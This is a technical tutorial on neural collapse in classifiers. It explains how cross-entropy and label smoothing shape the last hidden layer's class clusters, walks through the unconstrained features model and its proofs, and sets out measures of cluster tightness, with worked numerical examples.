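# Class clusters in a classifier's last hidden layer: how cross-entropy training forms them and how to read them

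## What the last hidden layer and the final linear layer compute

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "beaver" or "otter" for a photograph. A neural network does this with a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last hidden layer, which many papers call the penultimate layer, produces a vector h of d numbers, the activation vector of the input. The final linear layer turns h into a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

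When a classifier learns from labelled examples with cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the activation vectors of the training examples tend to form one tight cluster per class. The clusters sit equally far from one another, and the weight vectors of the final linear layer point at them. Researchers call the limiting case neural collapse. It affects, for instance, how much a second network can learn from the outputs of the first. Much of it results from the arithmetic of the final step, which can be done by hand.

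### From activation to loss

In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) write a classifier as three maps applied in order: a feature map from the input to h, a linear map with a bias from h to K scores (one per class), and softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Almost all of the network's parameters are in the feature map, but the other two maps matter more for understanding the geometry of the clusters.

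For each class k the final linear layer holds a weight vector w_k, with as many entries as h, and a single number b_k, the bias. The score of class k, its logit, is

z_k = h·w_k + b_k

where the dot product h·w_k multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is large when h is long and points the same way as w_k. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, call w_k the template of its class. In the image network of *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the last hidden layer has d = 2,048 activations and there are K = 1,000 classes, so the final linear layer holds 1,000 templates of 2,048 numbers each.

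Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* uses an example image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The ratio of any two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable.

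Training needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are. Cross-entropy compares them with a target distribution q:

loss = −(q_1 log p_1 + … + q_K log p_K)

A hard target puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on every other, so the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and if it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.30.

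A smoothed target mixes the hard target with the uniform distribution. With smoothing strength α and K classes, the correct class gets 1 − α + α/K and each other class gets α/K. For α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, that is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target. No finite set of logits gives a probability of exactly 1, so under a hard target, widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss. Under a smoothed target, a finite gap matches the target exactly, and a wider gap raises the loss. The lowest possible loss is then above zero, about 1.01 in the 1,000-class example, which matters when comparing the loss curves of networks trained with different targets.

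The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − q_k, the predicted probability minus the target probability. Training therefore lowers the logit of any class whose predicted probability exceeds its target and raises the logit of any class whose predicted probability falls short.

### Logits as distances

The pictures of clusters around templates rest on a link between the logit and a distance. Expanding the squared distance between h and a template gives

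|h − w_k|² = |h|² − 2h·w_k + |w_k|²

Solving for the dot product and adding the bias gives the logit in a new form:

z_k = ½|h|² − ½|h − w_k|² + (½|w_k|² + b_k)

The term ½|h|² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest of each logit is minus half the squared distance from h to the class's template, plus a correction that depends on the class but not on the input. If that correction is the same for all classes, the largest logit belongs to the nearest template and the probabilities depend only on the distances. Equal template lengths and equal biases are enough to make the correction the same.

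If the templates have different lengths, the class with the highest logit may not have the nearest template. Suppose one template is (1, 0), another is (3, 0), and both biases are zero. An activation vector at (1, 0) equals the first template, but its logits are 1 and 3, so the network picks the second class. Müller and colleagues remark that the squared template length is "usually constant across classes". This is typical but not guaranteed, so it makes sense to check a particular network's template lengths before reading its scores as distances.

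A bias can also make up for unequal lengths. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), a paper on recognising classes from a handful of examples, classifies by applying softmax to minus the squared distance between h and a centre c_k for each class. It shows that this is the same as using a linear layer with w_k = 2c_k and b_k = −|c_k|². Longer centres get a more negative bias, so the class with the nearest centre gets the highest score whatever the centres' lengths.

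*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes the biases by moving the origin of activation space. If the differences between one template and each of the others are linearly independent, there is a point at which all K logits are equal. When activations are measured from that point, the biases no longer affect the differences between logits, so the examples below set them to zero.

### The regular simplex, and three classes in a plane

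K templates of equal length point as far apart as possible when the angle between every pair is the same and the templates add up to zero. This arrangement is called a regular simplex, or simplex equiangular tight frame.

The angle follows in two lines, as Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, shows. Take vectors of length 1 and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, because the sum contains K products of a vector with itself and K(K − 1) products of different vectors. The sum is zero, so

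c = −1/(K − 1)

The squared length of the sum of any K unit vectors is at least zero, so the average cosine between pairs is at least −1/(K − 1). No arrangement can therefore make the cosine of every pair lower than that.

With two classes, the template vectors point in opposite directions. The angle between any two templates is 120 degrees for three classes, about 109.5 degrees for four (where the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron), and about 96.4 degrees for ten. At 1,000 classes it is about 90.06 degrees, so the templates of a large classifier in this state are very nearly at right angles. With K classes, the vectors form a regular simplex, which occupies K − 1 dimensions and, as Alcala and colleagues note, fits into a d-dimensional activation space only if K ≤ d + 1. If we write each hard target as a list of K numbers, a single 1 and the rest 0, and subtract 1/K from every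 entry, the K resulting vectors also form a regular simplex. Under suitable conditions, training drives the templates and class means towards this same shape.

The templates for three classes fit in a plane, so the numbers are easy to check. In this example, the three templates have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. An input of class 1 has an activation vector h that points in the same direction as its template w_1 but is four times as long, so h = 4w_1 = (4, 0).

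| Class | Template | Logit | Squared distance from h | Probability | Hard target | Smoothed target, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | 9 | 0.9951 | 1 | 0.9333 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.866) | −2 | 21 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0333 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.866) | −2 | 21 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0333 |

The logits differ by 6 and the squared distances by 12, twice as much, as the identity requires. The network gives class 1 a probability of about 0.995. Although w_1 is the nearest template to h, the distance between them is 3, while w_1 itself has length 1. "Nearest" means only that the other templates are farther away, so an activation cluster can lie well beyond its template, along the same line.

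At h = 4w_1, the loss with the hard target is about 0.005, and lengthening h reduces it further, to roughly 0.00001 at h = 8w_1. With the smoothed target, h = 4w_1 makes the prediction too confident. The loss is about 0.405, compared with a minimum of 0.291, and its slope p − q is about +0.06 for the correct logit and −0.03 for each of the others, so training would shorten h. Both targets favour the direction of w_1 here, but the smoothed target favours a shorter h.

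### Changes that leave the loss as it was

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. For example, the logits (4, −2, −2) and (104, 98, 98) give the same probabilities.

Moving h by a vector v changes the logit of class k by w_k·v. If that change is the same for all K classes, the predicted probabilities don't change, however long v is. Directions with this property are the unread directions. Beggas calls the set of them the "invisible subspace".

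An unread direction v must be at right angles to every difference between two templates. All of these differences are determined by K − 1 of them, such as each template minus the first. If those K − 1 differences are independent, each removes one of the d available dimensions, which leaves d − (K − 1) unread directions. For d = 2,048 and K = 1,000, that is 1,049, a little over half of the last hidden layer's dimensions.

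Papers that work with the null space of the weight matrix, the directions along which every logit stays constant, sometimes count 1,048 dimensions instead of 1,049 because the null space excludes the one direction that raises all logits equally. When the templates add up to zero, as in a regular simplex, no such direction exists and the null space itself has 1,049 dimensions.

The three-class example has no unread directions, because 2 − (3 − 1) = 0. If we add a third coordinate to the space and set it to zero in every template, the new coordinate's direction is unread. The activation vectors (4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 100) then give exactly the same probabilities, although the Euclidean distance between them is 100, far more than the distance between any two templates. So a cluster's measured tightness can be quite different in the whole activation space than in the part that affects the predictions.

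The loss also does not directly push h along these directions. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to h is the sum of (p_k − q_k)w_k over all classes. The coefficients add up to zero, so the gradient is always a combination of template differences, which are at right angles to every unread direction. If a cluster shrinks along an unread direction, something else must cause it, such as weight decay (a training penalty on the size of the weights) or updates to the parameters that all the activations share.

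The last hidden layer's activations can hold information about the input that the final linear layer discards. A network gives the same output for two inputs whose activations differ only in the null space. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) starts from this observation and uses the size of the null-space part to flag unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues tested a score of this kind on a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Given a random ImageNet photograph and a random picture of a texture, the score rated the texture as more unusual about 95.5% of the time, better than the scores they computed from logits.

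In some networks, every direction in activation space affects the logits. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give the example of ViT-B/16, an image network with d = 768 and 1,000 classes. Its templates can span the whole of activation space, in which case the logits preserve all the information in h. The highest probability alone preserves much less, because for any given input it responds, to first order, to movement along only one direction in the 768-dimensional space. Movement in other directions still changes the other probabilities. A regular simplex of 1,000 templates cannot fit into 768 dimensions, so the clusters in such a network must have a different geometry.

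### A short history

Szegedy and colleagues introduced smoothed targets as a training trick in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They argued that hard targets push a network to keep widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest. This may cause overfitting, and it makes the network less able to adapt because the slope of the loss with respect to each logit never exceeds 1 in size. With α = 0.1 on ImageNet, they reported that error fell by about 0.2 percentage points. The paper doesn't examine how smoothing affects the activations.

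Müller and colleagues studied that question in 2019 by projecting activations onto the plane through three templates. In that projection, smoothed targets gave much tighter clusters than hard ones. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that hard targets also lead to tight clusters if training continues long enough. They trained 480 models from three families of image network on seven datasets, with equal numbers of examples per class, and continued training well after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training data.

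Neural collapse is a pattern with four properties. Activations shrink onto their class means. The class means, measured from their common average, approach the vertices of a regular simplex. The final linear layer's templates line up with those means, up to a change of scale. The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

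## Working out the geometry that the targets call for

The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so an example's logits settle only where the two are equal. Because we know the targets before training starts, we can calculate from this alone how far apart the logits should end up. With a little more algebra and an assumption about what the earlier layers can produce, we can also work out how all the clusters are arranged.

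### How far ahead the correct logit should be

Suppose that all the wrong classes have the same logit and that the correct logit is higher by m. Call m the lead. Under a hard target the loss is then

loss = log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m))

With ten classes, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.059 when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by 5, and about 0.0004 when it exceeds them by 10. A wider lead always lowers the loss further, so hard targets alone don't set a scale for the logits.

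Under a smoothed target the slope reaches zero at a finite lead. The correct class is e^m times as probable as any wrong class, and in the target that ratio is (1 − α + α/K) divided by α/K. Setting the two equal gives

m = log(K(1 − α)/α + 1)

For K = 10 and α = 0.1 the best lead is 4.51, and for K = 1,000 it is 9.11. The lead grows with K because spreading the same α over more classes gives each one a smaller share.

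In the earlier three-class example, with templates of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, an activation at t·w_1 has a lead of 1.5t. For K = 3 and α = 0.1, the formula gives a best lead of 3.33, so the best activation is at about 2.2w_1. The activation h = 4w_1 has a lead of 6, which is why it was too long for the smoothed target.

### Why the wrong-class logits become equal

So far we have assumed that the wrong-class logits are equal. With smoothed targets, this follows if the prediction can match the target, since the target gives every wrong class α/K. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, give an argument that also holds when the correct class's probability has not reached its target. If that probability is fixed at p, the wrong classes share the remaining 1 − p, and their part of the loss is −α/K times the sum of the logarithms of their shares. The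 logarithm is strictly concave, so by Jensen's inequality this part of the loss is smallest only when the shares are equal. With three classes, α = 0.1 and p = 0.9, splitting the remainder into 0.09 and 0.01 instead of 0.05 and 0.05 adds about 0.034 to the loss.

This argument fails for hard targets, because the loss is −log p however the wrong classes divide the remaining probability. A different argument works if something limits the size of the logits. Beggas subtracts the mean from each logit vector, fixes the length of the result, and looks for the direction with the lowest loss. The loss depends on the sum of e^(z_j − z_k) over the wrong classes j, where k is the correct class. The exponential is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this sum is smallest for a given total of wrong-class logits when they are all equal. Among zero-mean vectors of a fixed length, the correct logit is also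 largest when the wrong-class logits are equal. The loss is therefore lowest in a single direction, the one with equal wrong-class logits and the largest correct logit. For example, the logits (2, −1, −1) have a loss of 0.095, while (2, 0, −2) have a loss of 0.143 even though the second vector is longer.

If nothing limits the size of the logits, the loss can approach zero without the classes forming a regular simplex. Beggas gives a three-class counterexample in which the logits for the three classes are t times (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2). The correct class has the largest logit in each, so all three losses go to zero as t grows. The cosines between the three vectors stay at −1/2, −1 and +1/2, whereas in a simplex all three would be −1/2. Something other than the hard targets must produce the symmetrical arrangement, and in ordinary training the obvious candidate is weight decay.

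### Why the examples of one class merge

The second averaging argument applies to examples of the same class. These examples share a target, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. If we replace the n activation vectors of a class with their mean, each example's logits become the mean of the old logits, so the average loss cannot rise. The average squared length of the activations falls unless they were already equal, so any penalty on squared length makes the merged arrangement strictly better. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for both hard and smoothed targets.

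In the three-class example, if one activation of class 1 is at 4w_1 and another is at 1.33w_1, their leads are 6 and 2, and their average hard-target loss is about 0.122. Moving both to their mean gives each a lead of 4 and lowers the average loss to 0.036. The sum of their squared lengths drops from 17.8 to 14.2.

The penalty also removes spread along the unread directions, which the loss leaves alone, because squared length counts every direction equally.

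Both steps assume that each activation can move in whatever way lowers the total. A real network computes all the activations from the inputs with one shared set of parameters, so moving one activation usually moves others.

### The unconstrained features model

The unconstrained features model turns that assumption into a definition. It drops every layer before the last hidden layer and treats the activation vector of each training example as a free variable, to be optimised together with the templates and biases. The quantity to minimise is

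average cross-entropy + ½λ_W Σ|w_k|² + ½λ_H Σ|h_i|² + ½λ_b |b|²

where λ_W, λ_H and λ_b set the strength of the penalties on templates, activations and biases. The inputs appear nowhere. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, justify this by noting that large networks have enough parameters to approximate almost any function of their training inputs. Ordinary training has no λ_H, because weight decay applies to parameters and not to activations. They answer that if the inputs are bounded, a limit on the weights of the earlier layers also limits the length of the activations.

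Zhu and colleagues prove what the best solutions look like when all classes have the same number of examples and d ≥ K. All n activations of a class coincide. The templates form a regular simplex. Each activation is its class's template multiplied by √(λ_W/(nλ_H)), and the biases are all equal. Guo and colleagues add the exact scale:

lead = log(K/(s + α) − K + 1), with s = √(KN)·√(λ_W λ_H)

This holds when s + α is below 1.

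Given the simplex, the scale takes only a few lines to derive. Let the templates have length w and the activations length a. The cosine between an activation and a wrong template is −1/(K − 1), so the lead is w·a·K/(K − 1). The two penalties add up to ½λ_W K w² + ½λ_H N a². By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this is at least s·w·a, and the ratio of lengths that Zhu and colleagues found reaches that minimum. One extra unit of lead therefore adds s(K − 1)/K to the penalty. It also lowers the loss by the gap between the target and predicted probabilities of the correct class. At the optimum the two are equal, which gives

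predicted probability of the correct class = 1 − (s + α)(K − 1)/K

and leaves (s + α)/K for each wrong class. These are exactly the entries of a smoothed target with strength s + α. The lead formula is the earlier one with s + α in place of α.

### Smoothing and weight decay enter as one sum

So in this model, weight decay has the same effect on the logits as extra smoothing. The table applies the formula to a few settings.

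| Classes K | s | α | Lead | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 6.90 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.51 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.41 | 0.901 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 11.50 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.11 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.00 | 0.890 |

A network with hard targets and s = 0.11 would have the same logits as one with α = 0.1 and s = 0.01. The model predicts the same shape for hard and smoothed targets, with only the scale changed. At fixed penalties, the lengths of templates and activations both grow as the square root of the lead. With ten classes and s = 0.01, going from hard targets to α = 0.1 therefore shortens both by about 20%. Guo and colleagues saw the same trend in trained image networks, where both average lengths fell as α rose. The model predicts no difference in tightness, since each class merges to a point with either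 kind of target. If smoothed clusters look tighter in practice, the cause must be how training approaches the optimum.

When s + α reaches 1, the best solution sets every template and activation to zero, so every class gets the same probability. With ten equal classes, 50,000 examples and hard targets, this happens once √(λ_W λ_H) reaches about 0.0014. This threshold depends on N because the model sums the activation penalty over examples but averages the loss.

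Predicting the lead for an actual network requires an estimate of s, because nobody sets it directly. Rearranging the formula gives s as K times the average wrong-class probability on the training examples, minus α. For example, a ten-class network with hard targets and an average wrong-class probability of 0.0001 behaves as if s were 0.001. The estimate is meaningful only if the wrong-class probabilities are close to equal, as the model requires.

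### No bad local minima

The objective is not convex, because the logits depend on products of templates and activations, so training could get stuck at a point worse than the simplex solutions above. Zhu and colleagues prove that for d > K and equal class sizes, every local minimum is one of those solutions. At every other point where the gradient vanishes, some direction curves downwards, so a small disturbance is enough for gradient descent to leave.

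The proof compares the problem with a convex one. For a given matrix of logits, the smallest total penalty on templates and activations that can produce it is √(λ_W λ_H) times the sum of the matrix's singular values. That sum is convex, so the problem has no bad local minima when written in terms of logits. To extend this result to templates and activations, the proof constructs an escape direction from a nonzero vector in the null space of the templates. Such a vector is guaranteed to exist only if d > K. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for d = K.

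They checked the prediction on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Three quite different optimisers, stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS, all led to collapse. Accuracy on new images still differed noticeably between the optimisers, so the geometry of the training activations doesn't determine how well a network generalises. They also trained networks with the templates fixed as a simplex from the start, and these reached the same accuracy as networks with learned templates.

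The solution is unique only up to rotation, so the model predicts lengths and angles but not the direction in which a particular class will lie. In many networks, the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the class means cannot average to zero. The simplex forms around their common mean instead, and the biases cancel the effect of that mean on the logits.

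Guo and colleagues use the closed form to explain why training with smoothed targets converged faster in their experiments. They compute the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero curvature at the optimum, for the templates with the activations held fixed and for the activations with the templates held fixed. Gradient methods tend to converge faster when this ratio is small. It equals K times the probability of the correct class, so smoothing always lowers it, but for K = 10 and s = 0.01 it falls only from 9.91 to 9.01. A change of about 9% seems too small to explain much of a speed-up, and the calculation applies only near the optimum.

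### Where the symmetry comes from

The regular simplex reflects the symmetry of the target vectors across classes and the equal number of training examples in each class.

In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) vary the target vectors in the unconstrained features model. They use squared loss, the squared distance between the logits and the target vector, which allows any vector as the target of a class. With equal class sizes, the examples of a class merge whatever the encoding, because they share a target and the penalty favours their mean. The alignment of templates with class means, however, depends on the encoding. If we rotate all the target vectors together, the best templates rotate with them while the activations stay where they were. So templates that point at their own clusters result from giving each class its own output coordinate.

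The geometry also depends on the penalty on the bias. With hard targets and squared loss, the class means form a regular simplex when this penalty is weak, and move towards right angles to one another as it grows. The same s as in the cross-entropy formula determines where this transition starts. The two shapes differ only by a shift, since subtracting the common mean from equal-length vectors at right angles leaves a simplex.

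Massion and colleagues leave open whether smoothed targets give a simplex under squared loss, but for an unpenalised bias the answer follows from their own results. They show that such a bias has the same effect as subtracting the mean from the targets. Subtracting the mean from smoothed targets gives the mean-subtracted hard targets multiplied by 1 − α, so the shape is the same as with hard targets. For cross-entropy, the closed form of Guo and colleagues already covers smoothing.

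Unequal class sizes break the symmetry in a way that matters more in practice. The gradient for a template is a sum over all training examples, so a class with many examples pushes the other classes' templates away from its own cluster more strongly than a rare class does. The templates of two rare classes get most of their push from the frequent classes, in the same direction, so they drift together. In the extreme case, which Fang and colleagues (2021) named minority collapse, the templates of the rare classes coincide.

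Thrampoulidis and colleagues (2022) found that, with hard targets and very weak penalties, the logits keep the symmetrical pattern even when the class sizes differ. The singular value decomposition of that logit matrix gives the templates and activations. For two rare classes of equal size and a frequent class R times as large, the angle between the two rare templates is 120 degrees at R = 1, about 94 degrees at R = 10 and about 62 degrees at R = 100. The angle between each rare template and the frequent one grows to about 149 degrees at R = 100.

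Stronger penalties make the rare classes merge completely. Separating two classes with n_r examples each lowers the loss at a rate of at most (1 − α)√n_r/N per unit of singular value, while the penalty rises at a rate of √(λ_W λ_H). If the penalty rises faster, the best solution has a single cluster for both classes. The condition for merging is therefore

(1 − α)√n_r ≤ N·√(λ_W λ_H)

For equal classes, with n_r = N/K, this reduces to s + α ≥ 1, the condition for everything to shrink to zero. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues set λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001. With those values, 50,000 examples and hard targets, two rare classes of up to 250 examples each would share one cluster, and the final linear layer could not tell them apart. Smoothing with α = 0.1 raises this limit to about 309 examples per class.

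### Putting the network back

The model's weakness is that it leaves out the inputs, so two nearly identical photographs can have activations arbitrarily far apart with no added penalty. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the CIFAR-10 images random labels. Wide enough networks still memorised the labels and their activations still collapsed, with wider networks collapsing more. That supports the model for networks with capacity to spare. The same study also compared ordinary weight decay with penalties placed directly on activations and templates. The two versions collapsed to a similar degree and had similar test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (78.42% and 77.92%).

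*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard cross-entropy training rarely reaches the predicted geometry, and traces this to the lengths of the vectors. If only the templates carry a penalty, a network can shrink them and lengthen the activations without changing any logit. In the formula, this is the case λ_H = 0, which makes s zero and leaves hard targets with no finite optimum. With smoothed targets the lead would still be 4.51 for ten classes, but nothing would fix the separate lengths of the templates and activations. The objection is weaker when weight decay covers all layers, since it then penalises the activations indirectly. The next section covers measurements of how close trained networks come to this geometry.

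Proofs about complete networks take the missing inputs into account. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that end in at least two linear layers and train by gradient descent with squared loss. Once the training error is low, all examples of a class have nearly the same outputs, so their activations can differ only along directions that the final layer ignores. Weight decay makes consecutive linear layers balanced, meaning that the earlier layer writes to the same directions that the later one reads, with matching strengths. The activations then have almost no component along the ignored directions, so examples of the same class have nearly the same activations.

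Jacot and colleagues prove that training reaches this state if the first layer has at least as many units as there are training examples and the activation function and starting weights meet certain conditions. They also prove that the class means are nearly at right angles to each other and line up with the templates if, in addition, training comes close to the best possible loss, or if the network fits the data almost exactly and remains stable at large learning rates. Both properties become more exact with more linear layers at the end of the network. The result is strong because it covers the training process itself, but it applies only to squared loss and to a first-layer width that few practical networks have.

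*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) covers cross-entropy and more familiar architectures. ResNets and transformers consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. The paper proves that, with equal class sizes and layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a fixed length, the best solutions of the full network approach those of an unconstrained features model as the number of blocks grows. A rough count shows why depth helps. If each of L blocks moves the activations 1/L of the way into place, each needs weights of size about 1/L, and the sum of their squares shrinks as 1/L. The earlier layers then add almost nothing to the weight decay penalty, as if the activations could be chosen freely. In blocks with two weight matrices, each matrix needs size about 1/√L, so the sum of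 squares stays constant. This fits the theorem's stricter condition for such blocks, that weight decay must vanish as depth grows.

Layer normalisation changes the scale formula because the activation length is now √d and only the templates carry a penalty λ. If the loss is an average over examples, the same calculation as before gives s = λ(K − 1)m/d, which depends on the lead m. With K = 10, d = 512 and λ = 0.0005, the lead is about 11.5 with hard targets and still 4.51 with α = 0.1, so smoothing dominates weight decay in this setting. The theorem describes only the best solutions and does not show that training finds them. Its guarantee is an approximation that becomes more accurate with depth.

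In networks without such blocks, penalising several layers can favour a different arrangement. Súkeník and others (2024) extended the unconstrained features model to several layers. According to the summary in *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026), solutions of lower rank, which occupy fewer dimensions, reach a lower loss than collapse to a simplex in some regimes.

A deep stack of penalised linear layers can favour clusters that are not equally far apart, even with only four classes. Suppose the logits are a product of L matrices, counting the free activations as one of them, all with the same penalty. The smallest total penalty is then proportional to the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of the logit matrix. If the clusters form a regular simplex and the correct logit leads each of the others by m, the matrix has three singular values proportional to m. If the clusters sit at the corners of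 a square, with a lead of m over the neighbouring classes and 2m over the opposite one, it has two singular values proportional to 2m. With L = 2, the ordinary model, the penalties are in the ratio 3 to 4, so the simplex has the lower penalty. With L = 4 the ratio is 3 to 2.83, so the square has the lower penalty, and its loss is no higher than the simplex's.

The structure of the inputs can also matter. Alqithami reports that Hong and Ling analysed shallow ReLU networks on data with an explicit signal and noise. Whether the activations collapsed depended on the architecture and the signal strength. When the signal was weak, the training activations could collapse while the network performed poorly on new data.

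## Measuring how tight and how symmetrical the clusters are

Neural collapse describes a limit that no real network reaches exactly. To measure how close a network has come, researchers record the activation vectors of its training examples and compute a few numbers from them. Papyan and colleagues introduced the standard measures, with at least one for each of the four properties.

### Means and spreads

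1. Save the network's parameters at the point in training that you want to study. Switch off dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, and make batch normalisation use its stored averages, so that the same image always gives the same h.
2. Run every training example through the network and collect h and the class label.
3. Average h within each class to get the class means μ_k, then average the K class means to get the overall mean μ.
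4. Subtract the overall mean from each class mean to get the centred class means, u_k = μ_k − μ.
5. Average (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over all examples to get the within-class covariance S_W.
6. Average u_k u_kᵀ over the classes to get the between-class covariance S_B.

Both covariances are d × d matrices. The diagonal of S_W contains the variance of the activations around their class means along each coordinate. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is the average squared distance from an activation to its class mean. S_B describes the spread of the class means around the overall mean in the same way.

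### The four measures

The first measure compares the spread inside classes with the spread between them:

within-class variation = tr(S_W S_B⁺) / K

Here tr is the trace and S_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S_B, used because S_B has no inverse when d ≥ K, as K centred class means span at most K − 1 directions. The pseudo-inverse divides by the variance of the class means in the directions where they differ and gives zero weight to all the others. The result is 0 when examples of the same class do not differ in any direction that separates the class means.

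The second property, simplex-shaped means, needs two numbers:

unequal lengths = standard deviation of |u_k| / average of |u_k|

unequal angles = average over pairs of classes of |cos(u_j, u_k) + 1/(K − 1)|

Both are 0 only if the class means form a regular simplex. Papyan and colleagues also compute both for the templates.

For the third, stack the templates into a matrix W and the centred class means into a matrix U of the same shape. Scale each matrix so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, and add up the squared differences:

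misalignment = |W/|W| − U/|U||²

A value of 0 means that every template equals its class mean times the same positive constant. The expression equals 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between the two matrices flattened into vectors, so the value is about 2 when the templates are unrelated to the means. Some papers report the square root instead, which is about 1.41 for unrelated templates.

The fourth measure is the share of examples whose highest-logit class differs from the class with the nearest mean. If it is 0, a nearest-mean rule could replace the final linear layer without changing any decision. Papyan and colleagues compute this measure on test examples, using class means from the training data, and compute the other measures on training examples.

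### Class separation, R²

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, use a single number instead:

R² = 1 − (average within-class distance) / (average overall distance)

The distance between two activation vectors is one minus their cosine. The averages include all pairs, even each example paired with itself, and give every class equal weight. R² is 1 when the activations within each class all point in the same direction, and 0 when examples of the same class are, on average, as far apart as examples in general.

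Comparing all pairs in a dataset of a million images would take too long, but one pass through the data is enough to find the average cosine within each class. If we scale every activation to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs in a class equals R², where R is the length of the class's mean vector. If the classes are also the same size, and their mean vectors have equal length and average to zero, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 1/R² − 1.

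### A worked example

Suppose three classes lie in a plane, with two examples each. The first class has examples at (5, 0) and (3, 0), the second at (−1, 3) and (−3, 3), and the third at (−1, −3) and (−3, −3). The class means are (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3), and the overall mean is (0, 0).

Every example lies 1 unit to the left or right of its class mean, so the diagonal entries of S_W are 1 and 0. The diagonal entries of S_B are (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8 and (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6. The off-diagonal entries of both matrices are zero. The first measure is therefore (1/8 + 0/6)/3, or about 0.042.

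The class means have lengths 4, 3.61 and 3.61. Their average is 3.74 and their standard deviation is 0.186, which gives a ratio of 0.050. The cosines between the means are −0.555, −0.555 and −0.385. In a regular simplex all three would be −0.5, and they differ from that value by 0.075 on average. With the templates of the earlier three-class example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), c is 0.9974 and the misalignment is 0.005.

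The nearest mean and the highest logit give the same class for all six examples. They would give different classes for a new example at (1, 1.6), which is nearer to the mean at (−2, 3) than to the one at (4, 0) but has a logit of 1 for the first class and 0.89 for the second.

For R², the first class has an average within-class distance of 0, because (5, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way. The other two classes each have an average of 0.053. The average across the three classes is 0.035 and the overall distance is almost exactly 1, so R² is 0.965.

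We can now add a third coordinate to every activation, +10 for the first example of each class and −10 for the second, and a third entry of zero to every template. The new coordinate is an unread direction, so the predictions stay the same.

| Measure | In the plane | With the third coordinate | Full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class variation | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Unequal lengths | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
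| Unequal angles | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Misalignment | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Nearest-mean disagreement | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| R² | 0.965 | 0.12 | 1 |

The pseudo-inverse leaves out the new spread, but R² includes it, so R² is better for judging how compact the activations are overall, for example before training a new classifier on them. It is also convenient for comparing networks trained with different losses, because it always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no templates or pseudo-inverse. But it can't show whether the clusters have the predicted arrangement. If each of two classes has collapsed to a single point, R² is 1 even if the two points are only one degree apart.

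### The 480-network study

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet designs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They tried 10 learning rates for each design on ImageNet (30 networks) and 25 on each of the other six datasets (450 networks). For each pair of design and dataset, they kept the network with the lowest test error at the end of training, so the published curves describe 21 networks.

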